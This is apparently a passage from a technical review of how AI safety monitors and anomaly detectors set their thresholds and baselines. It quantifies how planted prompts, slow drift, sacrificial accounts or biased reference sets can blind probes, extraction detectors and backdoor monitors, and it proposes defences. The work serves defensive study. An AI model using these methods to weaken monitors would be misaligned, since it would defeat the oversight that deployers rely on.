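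$$r\,\frac{v}{1-v}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-v}{n}\right)^{i}\right].$$

With a window of 1,000 points and 10% of the incoming points poisoned, the attacker achieves 95% of the possible shift after about 3,300 points, of which about 330 are poisoned. Continuing the attack then adds almost nothing to the shift, and if the attacker stops, normal data moves the centre back.

The limit applies to the centre's average position, so random variation can move the centre slightly past it. A larger window reduces this variation but doesn't change the limit. In a simulation with a 5% share and a window of 100,000, the centre followed the formula closely over 500,000 steps.

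### Halting updates after too many false alarms

The calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting normal points as the ball moves, which is too optimistic. Normal points on the side away from the target may fall outside the ball. The detector then discards them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker's share of the accepted data rises. The centre then moves further, and more normal points fall outside the ball.

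Kloft and Laskov therefore propose watching the false-positive rate on normal data. If it exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and can stop updating. With this rule in place, and if normal data is symmetric around the original centre along the direction of attack, the expected shift is at most

$$r\,\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}.$$

At a 10% attacker share, the bound is 0.117*r* if the defender tolerates a false alarm rate α of 0.5%, barely above the earlier 0.111*r*. It rises to 0.235*r* if α is 10%. The halt keeps enough normal data in the average for the limit on the attacker's share to hold. The halt can't replace that limit, because at a 50% share the bound is about *r* even when α is 0.5%.

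To apply the rule, a defender can hold new data in a queue, for example for 24 hours, and add it to the average only after estimating the false-positive rate. The estimate requires examples known to be normal, since an alarm on unlabelled data might be correct. The defence therefore depends on a small trusted set. It also makes an availability attack possible, because an attacker who can trigger the halt can freeze the baseline and let it go stale.

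### Tests on web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on web requests recorded over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They drew 2,950 normal requests from a total of 145,069. The harmful requests were 69 examples of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing a system's defences. An exploit is an input that makes a vulnerable program run an intruder's code. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. Without poisoning, it scored 0.987 out of 1 on a version of the AUROC that counts only false-positive rates below 1%.

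In one test, the attacker sent all the new data to a detector that held 250 points and dropped the nearest neighbour of each new one. Hiding an exploit took enough poison to replace roughly 5 to 88 of those points, or 2% to 35%. The centre moved about half as fast as the theory predicts for dropping the average. Kloft and Laskov attribute the difference to the approximations needed to turn an ideal poison point into a real request. A point in the detector's space may not correspond to any valid sequence of bytes, and their workaround can produce long, conspicuous requests.

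They then calculated what share of the traffic an attacker would need to hide each exploit from a detector trained on 1,000 requests. The shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, and 15 of the 20 exploits required more than 13%. They checked the two extremes by simulating attacks on the rule that drops the average.

| Exploit | Shift needed | Predicted share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
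| Alt-N WebAdmin | 0.058*r* | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179*r* | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions are close, given how much the theory simplifies, but the shifts are tiny. Every exploit lay within 0.18*r* of the edge of the ball, where keeping every data point would have given hardly any extra protection. With 1,000 clean points and full control of the new data, an attacker would need about 196 poison points to hide the most distant exploit if the detector kept everything, and about 179 if it used the fixed window.

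Such small shifts may also cause few false alarms. Suppose a normal request lies 0.95*r* from the centre, at right angles to the attack. After the centre moves by 0.18*r*, the request is 0.967*r* away and still passes. In a space with many dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any attack, so the false-positive rate may barely change. Kloft and Laskov measured this rate on 500 normal requests kept out of training. It started at about 0.1%, and they judged 0.5% a reasonable level for the halt, high enough not to disrupt normal operation.

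### Conditions an AI monitor would have to meet

To use the limit *rv*/(1 − *v*), a defender has to know what share of the data an attacker could supply. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating 5% or more of the traffic at a busy website could be prohibitively expensive, but many AI deployments are much smaller. If an internal assistant handles 200 normal requests a day, 36 poison requests a day would be enough to shift the average by 0.179*r*.

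If the baseline is an agent's own record and the attacker controls the agent, the attacker supplies 100% of the data and the limit on how far the average can move disappears. The defender can then restrict only the speed of the drift. *ConfGuard* (2026) presents a monitor that does this for AI agents that schedule maintenance based on predictions of how long a machine will last. An attacker who falsifies sensor readings can lower a healthy machine's predicted life until the agent orders needless repairs. The monitor caps the size of each step it accepts into the machine's history. In one configuration, an idealized attacker needed at least 3.4 time windows to cause a false alarm. The cap doesn't stop the drift, but it leaves a steady downward trend in the history that someone could notice.

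An attacker's share is hard to measure even on a shared service, because one person can open many accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies campaigns that spread queries over many accounts to copy an AI model from its answers. In one test, the attacker gave the most distinctive 30% of the queries to five sacrificial accounts. The monitor still detected the campaign 92% of the time, but it flagged none of the attacker's other 45 accounts. Banning the flagged accounts would therefore leave most of the attacker's accounts in the baseline. A different method of selecting accounts resisted this tactic.

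The limit is also useful only if distance from the centre corresponds to harm. This was roughly true of the web exploits, but it is harder to achieve for language and agents' actions. A command that deletes a temporary folder and one that deletes a customer database may differ by a single word. If both lie inside the ball, the attacker can delete the database without first poisoning the average.

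Shrinking the ball helps when harmful points lie just outside it. Reducing the radius *r* by 10% would raise the share needed for the WebDAV exploit from about 15% to 24%. It would also cause more false alarms, possibly many more if most normal points lie near the edge. The radius must also stay fixed, or at least be something the attacker can't influence. Kloft and Laskov assume that staff set it by hand, and warn that updating it automatically would let an attacker poison it too. A threshold set at a percentile of recent scores carries the same risk.

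The analysis assumes that the average of normal behaviour stays fixed. If it moves, the drift adds directly to the shift the attacker causes. With a 10% attacker share and an innocent drift of 0.1*r* in the same direction, the centre moves by 0.21*r*, enough to hide any of the 20 exploits. The false-alarm halt may not help, since an innocent change can trigger it too.

The study of model copying tested both a moving and a frozen baseline. Its monitor regularly updated its baseline of normal queries. When a campaign started abruptly, the monitor caught it 95% of the time. When the attacker instead increased the volume steadily over the eight weeks used for calibration, the monitor caught the same campaign at full volume only 12% of the time. A frozen baseline from the early weeks raised detection to 44%, with a false-positive rate of 5.2%, but on later weeks it sharply reduced detection for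 every detector in the study.

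## Planted items in the reference set of a language-model monitor

Kloft and Laskov's limit applies to a baseline that is an average. An attacker who supplies 1% of the data can shift such an average by only about 1% of the ball's radius. For many language-model monitors, the defender instead sets the alarm threshold just above the scores of all but the few highest-scoring harmless prompts in the stored set. Those few prompts determine the threshold, so an attacker who writes 1% of the stored set can control it entirely.

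### How a probe gets its threshold

Shire and Kim studied a probe that reads a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes at every layer for each prompt. To get a score, they averaged one layer's activations over the whole prompt, multiplied each average by a weight and added the results. They learned the weights from 4,000 prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The model computes its activations anyway, so running the probe takes little extra computation.

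Shire and Kim set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate using harmless prompts held out of this training data. With 1,000 stored prompts, the threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score, and with 5,000 it is about the fiftieth-highest. The other 99% of the prompts affect the threshold only by scoring below it. Relying on so few scores makes the threshold noisy even when the set is clean. With 1,000 prompts, the actual false-positive rate typically misses the 1% target by about 0.3 percentage points.

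The worst model update in the study turned the raw model Mistral-7B v0.1 into an assistant. It pushed the false-positive rate above 15% while the AUROC barely changed. Harmful prompts scored higher too, so the true-positive rate rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. In 90.5% of 63 tests on a separate group of updates, changes in the mean and spread of the scores for harmless prompts accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. Such changes can leave the order of the scores, and therefore the AUROC, almost unchanged.

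Scoring the stored prompts again is a much better check. Shire and Kim compared the two methods on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. Checking how many stored prompts reached the old threshold caught 93.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. A rule based on the AUROC caught 1.9%. If the count has changed, the deployer can reset the threshold to the new tenth-highest score. This restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the detection rate. After the reset, the probe on the updated Mistral model caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, slightly fewer than before the update.

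### Ten planted prompts

Suppose the stored set holds *n* harmless prompts, and an attacker adds *m* prompts that score higher than all of them. Only a share α of the enlarged set may reach the threshold, and the planted prompts take *m* of those places. The number of places left for harmless prompts is

$$k=\alpha(n+m)-m=\alpha n-(1-\alpha)m.$$

Shire and Kim calculated that with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, *k* reaches zero at about 10.1 planted prompts. Prompts come in whole numbers, so ten are enough.

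In an invented example, the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts follow the same curve centred on 2.5. The attacker plants the highest-scoring prompts from a pool of 1,000 harmful ones.

| Planted prompts | Harmless prompts at or above the threshold | Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.33 | 57% |
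| 5 | 5 | 2.58 | 47% |
| 9 | 1 | 3.09 | 28% |
| 10 | 0 | 4.83 | 1% |

Each of the first nine planted prompts raises the threshold past one more harmless prompt. With the tenth, the ten highest scores all belong to planted prompts, so the threshold jumps to the lowest of these, well within the range of scores for harmful prompts.

Shire and Kim found the same pattern in all nine comparisons in which they poisoned the stored set. They planted existing harmful prompts, choosing those the probe scored highest after the update. Five planted prompts in a set of 1,000 lowered detection by at least ten percentage points in four of the comparisons. With ten, the probe flagged between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 35.1% to 72.1% after a reset on clean prompts. An attacker who picks the ten highest scorers from a pool of about 1,000 would produce rates this low, because the threshold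 then sits at the top 1% of harmful scores and only about 1% of other harmful prompts can reach it.

The attacker doesn't have to use harmful prompts, because some harmless prompts also score high, such as a history question that mentions weapons. Shire and Kim also planted the highest-scoring harmless prompts, and needed at least as many of them as harmful prompts to do the same damage. But a reviewer who checks the set for harmful content would have no reason to remove the harmless ones.

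The attacker must be able to write to the stored set, as a supplier of the prompts or an insider could, and must know the probe well enough to predict which prompts score highest. Shire and Kim assumed this access and did not show that anyone has it. They tested the attack only on sets of 1,000 prompts. By the formula, a set of 5,000 would take about fifty planted prompts, which would be no harder to plant for a supplier who provides 1% of the set.

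The timing helps the attacker because planted prompts have no effect until the next reset, which follows a model update, when the deployer already expects the threshold to move.

### Resetting the threshold from live traffic

A deployer could avoid keeping a stored set by resetting the threshold from users' prompts. The deployer records what share of prompts reaches the threshold before the update, then sets the new threshold so that the same share reaches it afterwards. Shire and Kim tested this on samples of 1,000 prompts, 1% of them harmful, and the false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target.

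The method assumes that the share of harmful prompts stays the same. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, the extra high scores pushed the threshold up, and the probe caught only 20.5% to 32.0% of harmful prompts. At 25%, it caught less than 7%. Even without a planned attack, a wave of misuse just after an update would make the probe miss most of it.

Poisoning live traffic took about twice as many prompts as poisoning the stored set. At 1% contamination, the probe still flagged 15.3% to 48.9% of harmful prompts, but at 2% it flagged no more than 1.8%. More prompts are needed because ordinary traffic already contains some harmful ones. In a sample of 1,000, about ten harmless prompts and four to seven harmful ones reach the old threshold, so the deployer looks for roughly the fifteenth-highest score instead of the tenth. Filling all of those places takes more than ten planted prompts, and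 twenty are enough. Anyone with an account can still send that many. Monitors that keep learning from their traffic are constantly exposed to the same problem.

### A detector that compares averages

Planted items do less damage when the monitor compares averages. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) studies another monitor for campaigns that copy a language model from its answers. Each query may look innocent, so the detector tests 1,500 at a time. It represents each query as a point, with similar meanings close together, and measures how far the whole batch is from samples of past harmless queries.

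The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity of queries within each group with the average similarity between the groups. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of harmless samples and set the threshold at the distance that 95% of the pairs stayed below. This threshold is also a percentile, but each distance averages over many queries, so a single planted query cannot produce an extreme distance.

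Liu and colleagues then added the attacker's queries to the set of past harmless queries and recalculated the threshold. The table shows the share of batches the detector flagged, averaged over 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic.

| Contamination of the reference set | Clean traffic | 5% of traffic hostile | 10% of traffic hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
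| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The pattern looks erratic but follows from the definition of the MMD. Suppose a share *p* of the traffic and a share *c* of the reference set come from the attacker. Both are then mixtures of the same two kinds of query, and the squared distance between them is

$$(p-c)^2D,$$

where *D* is the squared distance between purely hostile and purely harmless queries. Only the difference between the two shares matters. Four entries in the table have a difference of five points, and they all lie between 57.4% and 62.7%. When the shares are equal, the hostile traffic looks exactly like the reference set and almost nothing triggers the alarm.

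This also explains why 1% contamination lowered detection much more when 5% of the traffic was hostile than when 10% was. At 5%, it reduced the squared distance by 36%, and detection roughly halved because the distance was already close to the threshold. At 10%, the squared distance fell by 19% and detection by only 1.4 percentage points. When all of the traffic was hostile, the detector flagged every batch at every level of contamination.

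Heavy contamination is also easy to notice. When planted items make up 5% of the reference set, the detector flags most clean batches because they now differ from it. This would suit an availability attack, but an attacker who wants to stay hidden would do better with 1%, which weakens detection without changing the false-positive rate.

Averaging over 1,500 queries suits this task because copying a model takes many queries. It would miss a single dangerous request, which hardly changes the average of a batch. A monitor for individual prompts has to score them one at a time, although it could still use averages to set its threshold.

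### Asking whether trusted examples explain an output

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process, even if they seem normal. Its baseline is a trusted set of examples that the model handles in the ordinary way. Researchers often test it on models with a backdoor, because then they know which outputs are abnormal.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measured how well the trusted examples explain each new output. They made a long series of small random changes to the model's parameters and, after each change, recorded how strongly the model still favoured its original answer to each example. If two examples depend on the same internal process, the changes should affect them similarly, so their records should correlate. An output whose record correlates poorly with those of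 the trusted examples is suspicious.

Keenan and colleagues ran their contamination test on an image classifier, not a language model. The backdoor was a faint pattern that made the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer when blended into a picture. They put pictures with the same pattern into the trusted set and measured the AUROC for two ways of scoring a picture. The first averages the picture's correlation with every trusted example. The second averages its correlation with the trusted examples in each class, such as aeroplanes, and keeps the highest average.

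| Contamination | AUROC, average over all examples | AUROC, best class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 |

A picture with the backdoor pattern correlates well with the planted 5% of the trusted set and poorly with the rest, so its overall average rises only a little. The best-class method performs better without planted pictures, but they weaken it more. It keeps only the highest class average, and the planted pictures could make up about a third of the class that the backdoor produces if they all count towards that class. Pictures with a different backdoor pattern had almost no effect at 5%, so an attacker has to plant examples of the backdoor they intend to use.

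### What averaging and the AUROC each explain

The three results look very different. Ten planted prompts in a thousand (1%) nearly disable a probe. The same share halves the copying detector's performance in its hardest setting, but the image monitor's AUROC stays above 0.87 even when 5% of the items are planted.

The choice of metric does not explain the difference between the probe and the copying detector, since both studies measured detection at a threshold. Averaging probably explains most of it, and some of Shire and Kim's other tests support this. One repair they tested re-estimates the mean and spread of each activation from live traffic and leaves the threshold unchanged. Lowering its detection rate by ten points took at least ten times as much contamination as it did for the methods that reset the threshold. However, this repair left the false-positive rate at about 5 to 24 times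 its target, which makes it unusable despite its resistance to poisoning. The high rate also means that many harmful prompts were probably well above the threshold to begin with, so the comparison may favour averaging somewhat.

In the bell-curve example, the mean of the clean harmless scores plus 2.33 standard deviations gives the same threshold as the tenth-highest score. Ten planted prompts reduce detection from 57% to 44% if the defender uses this formula, compared with 1% if the defender uses the tenth-highest score.

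The image monitor's result also depends on the choice of metric. The ten planted prompts in the bell-curve example move only the threshold, so they would leave the AUROC at 0.96. Planted pictures change the image monitor's scores, so its AUROC falls, but that drop understates how much detection falls at a low false-positive rate. If normal and backdoored pictures had bell-shaped scores with equal spread, a drop in AUROC from 0.997 to 0.878 would mean that detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell from about 94% to 25%. For the method that averages over all examples, detection would fall from about 76% to 41%.

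Even these estimates assume that the threshold stays at the right false-positive rate. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a user could set the threshold to flag a fixed share of the trusted examples, such as 5%. Planted pictures would probably be among the most suspicious of these examples. At 5% contamination, they could make up all of the flagged examples, as the ten prompts did with the probe. Keenan and colleagues didn't test this, so nobody knows how well their monitor would detect backdoors if both its scores and its threshold were poisoned.

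### Honest choices of reference set

A reference set can distort a threshold without any attack. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The thresholds were set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, a detector called MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the language model. Most other detectors also exceeded 5%. Setting the thresholds on an equally small sample from ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms, so the small size of the Dolly sample wasn't the cause.

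A monitor's threshold can also flag different shares of two sets of real users' prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set the thresholds of seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds set on LMSYS-Chat-1M flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

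Karne also counted misses among 344 harmful requests that a model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Changing the reference set from WildChat to LMSYS raised misses from 245 to 330 for the monitor Qwen3Guard and from 177 to 258 for another monitor, WildGuard. Neither choice is obviously wrong, so an insider who wanted a weaker monitor could argue for the collection with more high-scoring prompts, and every prompt in it would be genuine.

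Some monitors also use reference examples to calculate the scores themselves. MTK compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with examples of a jailbreak called SAA, which adds a suffix to a harmful request, and reset the threshold. On the language model Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven kinds of jailbreak fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. A defender who adds examples of the latest attack could therefore weaken the monitor against older ones.

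Such gaps were hard to see from the AUROC. On Llama-3, the AUROC for SAA was 0.918 with the original examples, but the detector caught almost no SAA prompts at a 5% false-positive rate. On Llama-2, detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the measured false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. When scores bunch together like this, an attacker needs only a small shift in the threshold to change the detection rate greatly.

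The examples in a trusted set can also accidentally share a feature unrelated to safety. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. Every trusted example mentioned Alice, so a detector could do well just by noticing a different name. When Johnston and colleagues used a variety of names for both roles, detection got worse on most tasks.

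### Protecting the stored set

The most direct defence is to restrict who can write to the set. A deployer can record where each prompt came from, require a second person to approve changes, and keep a cryptographic hash of the file. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. Shire and Kim recorded hashes of the data files for their experiments. A hash won't detect prompts that a supplier planted before the deployer computed it, so it works best for sets that the deployer collected directly.

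Only about ten prompts in a thousand determine the probe's threshold. This is the probe's main weakness, but it also makes inspection quick, because a reviewer can read the thirty highest-scoring prompts in a few minutes. Harmful prompts should stand out among them. Harmless prompts that score high won't, but the reviewer can still check whether an unusual number of them came from one supplier or arrived shortly before an update.

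After a reset, the deployer should also run the probe on a separately stored set of labelled harmful prompts. If the probe normally catches 40% of them, it will flag about 20 out of 50, but with ten planted prompts in the reference set, it would flag at most one in a typical run. Shire and Kim tested this kind of check only against a different attack, but a drop this large would be hard to miss. Like the test set of known intrusions that Barreno and colleagues proposed, the labelled set can test only for the harms it includes, and it must stay secret.

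A separate sample of harmless prompts can reveal the same attack. A probe with a 1% false-positive rate should flag about ten in a thousand, and the chance that it flags none is less than one in 20,000. Either check is less likely to catch a smaller attack. With five planted prompts, the probe flags about five harmless prompts in a thousand, and a sound probe would flag five or fewer about 7% of the time. However, the smaller attack also reduces the probe's detection rate much less.

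Robust estimates limit the damage when planted prompts get past these checks. The simplest method is to set a lower threshold in advance. If the deployer uses the twentieth-highest score instead of the tenth-highest, ten planted prompts can raise the threshold only to the tenth-highest score among the genuine prompts. The drawback is a false-positive rate of about 2% when the set is clean.

The deployer could also calculate the threshold from the median and the median absolute deviation, as ANTIDOTE did for network traffic. In the bell-curve example, ten planted prompts would then reduce detection only from 57% to 55%. But Shire and Kim found that, in eight of nine comparisons, the top 1% of real harmless scores began further out than a bell curve predicts, so a threshold based on that curve would flag too many harmless prompts. The deployer would have to fit a more realistic curve, which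 also requires clean data.

For the copying detector, Liu and colleagues recommend a trusted initial set, controlled updates, regular checks on recent data and robust estimates of the reference, but they tested none of these against contamination. Their results do suggest a simple check for batch monitors. A deployer can compare the reference set with a small sample known to be clean. If the two differ more than clean samples normally do, someone may have contaminated the set. The check would catch 5% contamination more often than not. It would usually miss 1% contamination, because in their tests clean batches triggered the alarm no more often with a 1% contaminated reference set than with a clean one.

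## Detectors that update themselves from unlabelled traffic

To poison a stored set of prompts, an attacker has to get items past whoever compiles it, but some detectors compile their own set by adding new examples according to their own verdicts. The detector in *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) stores each jailbreak it detects and trains on it while in use. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a detector that stores both attacks and harmless prompts. It first holds new samples in a short-term memory to prevent contamination, but the system itself decides which ones to keep. *JailDAM* (2025) updates its memory during use with little human supervision. Ordinary security software also works this way. Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) warn in *From Noise to Signal* that statistical detectors, such as the one in the log-analysis platform OpenSearch, may lose sensitivity when abnormal behaviour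 persists.

Such updates can keep a detector accurate over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week with its own verdicts as labels cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about as good as weekly retraining on human labels.

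The method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector could usually recognize a new variant before training on it. It failed on completely new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it.

### How one error leads to another

In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) studied detectors that look for outliers, meaning inputs unlike the data a system was built for. One common design stores suspected outliers and scores a new input higher if it resembles them. If the detector stores an unusual but normal input by mistake, similar normal inputs will score higher, so the detector is more likely to store them too.

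In Balachandran's model of this process, *p* is the share of the memory that is already wrong, and the chance that the next admission is wrong is *a* + *bp*. The number *a* is the error rate with a clean memory, and *b* measures how strongly old errors produce new ones. The wrong share rises while *a* + *bp* is greater than *p* and falls while it is smaller. It therefore settles where the two are equal:

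$$p=\frac{a}{1-b}.$$

If *a* is 0.04 and *b* is 0.5, the memory settles at 0.04/(1 − 0.5), or 8% wrong. If *b* is 0.95, it settles at 0.04/(1 − 0.95), or 80% wrong. For example, when a memory is 10% wrong, the next admission has a 9% chance of being wrong if *b* is 0.5, which pulls the share of errors down. If *b* is 0.95, the chance is 13.5%, which pushes the share up. If *b* is 1 or more, or if the formula gives a value above 1, the memory fills entirely with errors.

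The memory settles in the same state whatever it contains at the start, so the errors will return if a defender cleans it once but keeps the same admission rule.

### Collapse in 96 settings

Balachandran tested the model in 96 settings, each combining normal data, outliers and a neural network that turns images, text or documents into lists of numbers. Outliers made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the traffic and arrived either at random or in bursts. The main experiment did not include an attacker.

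When outliers were at most 10% of the traffic and came in bursts, over 90% of the inputs stored in memory as outliers were normal. Updating lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.163 on average, and by 0.114 in a repeat with fresh random seeds. With 1% outliers in bursts, updating made the detector worse in all 96 settings.

The model fitted well. Across 4.3 million admissions, *a* was about 0.048 and *b* about 0.947, which predicts that 91% of the memory is wrong. These figures average over very different conditions, so the table shows Balachandran's estimates for each share of outliers, along with the percentage of the memory they predict is wrong.

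| Outliers in the traffic | *a* | *b* | Implied wrong share, *a*/(1 − *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

When only 1% of inputs are outliers, old errors have little effect. The detector adds a fixed share of every batch to its memory, and most batches contain no outliers, so it has to store normal inputs even when its memory is clean. Feedback from old errors becomes important only when outliers are more common. This may also explain why weekly retraining worked for Piet and colleagues. Their detector started with a month of human labels and a very low error rate, and it did not have to find a set number of jailbreaks.

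Alignment monitors more often keep a memory of normal behaviour, and the errors in it are outliers stored as normal. Balachandran also tested this design, which lost only 0.026 AUROC under the same conditions. Its *b* was 0.04 with 5% outliers, but 0.56 with 10% and 0.96 with 50%. The danger depends on how much of the traffic the attacker supplies, as it does for the running averages that Kloft and Laskov studied.

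Turning off updates avoids the collapse but leaves the threshold out of date. Balachandran set a threshold on the training data for a 10% false-positive rate, but the rate on the test data was 19.4%. The normal test data was more spread out than the training data, and correcting for a change in its average did not help.

### Admission against a frozen reserve

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, keeps a fixed reserve of 1,500 normal inputs. It compares each candidate only with this reserve and stores the candidate as an outlier only if it looks more unusual than nearly all of the reserve inputs. In the configuration tested, a candidate had to rank with roughly the nine most unusual inputs in the reserve. The contents of memory no longer affect what is added to it, so *b* disappears from the model. WARDEN also has no quota, so a batch with few unusual inputs may add nothing.

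Balachandran proved that the rate of wrong admissions in this configuration can't exceed about 0.62 per batch of 64 inputs. The limit holds even if an attacker has seen the reserve and the program code and designs every outlier, because a wrong admission here is a normal input, which the attacker doesn't control. The argument doesn't apply to a memory of normal behaviour, where wrong admissions are the attacker's own inputs, which the attacker can design to look ordinary.

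In 4,800 runs, at most 11.1% of WARDEN's memory was wrong, and its false-positive rate averaged 5.6% against a target of 10%. But it didn't detect outliers any better than a detector without updates, and its AUROC is the same by design because it ranks inputs by the frozen score. WARDEN can also raise an alarm when an input resembles the stored outliers, but the median gain in detection was zero. Reserving half of the permitted false alarms for this check lowered the detection rate by a median of 11 percentage points.

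For these detectors, then, a clean memory was safe but useless. The same may not be true of jailbreaks, where weekly retraining clearly helped.

The limit on wrong admissions also depends on the reserve resembling current normal traffic. In the experiments, the reserve came from the same data as the test traffic, but a deployer often has only older data. If normal traffic has drifted since that data was collected, more of it will look unusual and enter the memory by mistake.

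A frozen reserve doesn't prevent evasion either. In a separate test, Balachandran moved each outlier towards the most similar normal input in the reserve. Although WARDEN's memory stayed clean throughout, its detection rate fell from 61.5% to 4.1% when the outliers moved halfway and to 0.4% when they moved three quarters of the way.

Balachandran proposes a method called CDC, which resets the outdated threshold from live traffic. Shire and Kim also reset the threshold this way, but they assumed a constant share of harmful prompts, whereas CDC uses a cautious estimate of the current share. If this estimate is 5% and the target false-positive rate is 10%, CDC aims to flag at most 9.5% of all traffic. Even if every flagged input were normal, CDC would flag only 9.5 of every 95 normal inputs, or 10%.

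In 1,695 runs with substantial drift, CDC's false-positive rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded the target. In exchange, it missed more outliers, with a median detection rate 67% of what a threshold set with correct labels would have achieved.

### Two explanations for the same data

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose a monitor's old threshold flagged 10% of normal inputs, and 145 of the latest 1,000 inputs now reach it. There are two possible explanations:

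- All 1,000 inputs are normal, but innocent drift has made high scores more common.
- The traffic contains 950 normal inputs, of which 95 reach the threshold as before, and 50 harmful ones, which all reach it.

If the scores of the harmful inputs are distributed exactly like those of the highest-scoring tenth of normal inputs, the two cases produce identical unlabelled data. Any method that uses only this data must set the same threshold in both.

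To keep the false-positive rate at 10% in the first case, the monitor can flag only 100 of the 1,000 inputs. It has to raise its threshold until only the top 100 of the 145 still reach it. In the second case, the same threshold catches the same proportion of the harmful inputs, 100/145 or 69%. In general, if α is the permitted false-positive rate and π is the share of harmful inputs, the monitor can catch at most

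$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

of them. With α = 0.10 and π = 0.05, this is 0.10/(0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 0.69.

The limit falls as attacks become more common. With α still at 0.10, it is 92% when 1% of inputs are harmful and 53% when 10% are. It also falls when the defender permits fewer false alarms. Many language-model monitors are designed for a 1% false-positive rate, and at that rate the limit is about 17% when 5% of inputs are harmful.

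These are worst-case figures, and a monitor can catch more harmful inputs if they score much higher than any normal input. CDC's 67% is close to the 69% limit, but Balachandran points out that this doesn't make CDC nearly optimal, because the outliers in the experiments were easier to tell apart from normal inputs than they would be in the worst case.

### What can tell drift from an attack

The limit applies only if innocent drift and an attack are both possible explanations. A defender can keep the old threshold if they know that normal traffic hasn't changed, or safely reset it if they know that there is no attack. They can also tell the two apart if they know that harmful inputs look different from anything innocent drift could produce. Unlabelled data alone cannot confirm any of these assumptions.

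The assumption can come from outside the data. The maintenance monitor in *ConfGuard* assumes that a machine's remaining life cannot increase, and that it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. The monitor compares each new prediction with the median of earlier accepted predictions, adjusted for elapsed time. With this rule, the share of cases in which a covert attacker could trigger needless work on a healthy machine fell from 52.9% to 4.6%. The share in which the attacker could hide a coming failure fell from 15.1% to zero.

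Even with a physical law, a monitor that updates only from readings it accepts may follow one false alarm with another, because wrongly rejecting a reading leaves its history out of date. On one dataset, a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean readings flagged 14%, because the calibration had assumed that the monitor accepted every reading. Calibrating the monitor on complete machine histories, while running it exactly as in use, fixed this. Language-model agents rarely obey such a simple law, so defenders will usually need labels.

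A few labels can help a lot. In the example above, a reviewer could check ten of the 145 high-scoring inputs at random. If 50 of the 145 are harmful, the chance of finding none among the ten is about 1%. If 1% of the traffic is harmful, the reviewer has to check nearly 40 high-scoring inputs to have the same chance of finding a harmful one. With enough correct labels to set the right threshold in each case, a monitor could catch all the harmful inputs in the example and still keep false alarms at 10%. But the reviewer has to recognize harm that the monitor's score cannot distinguish from ordinary behaviour.

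Piet and colleagues tested an automatic source of such evidence. Their second detector separates a suspected jailbreak from the question it accompanies, combines it with known harmful questions and checks whether a language model answers them. The verdict depends on what the jailbreak does, so stored traffic cannot distort it. At a 1% false-positive rate, this detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the self-trained detector, but it found some new attacks that the self-trained detector had missed. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, since its false alarms may make it unsuitable for automatic retraining.

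### Drifts that standard tests miss

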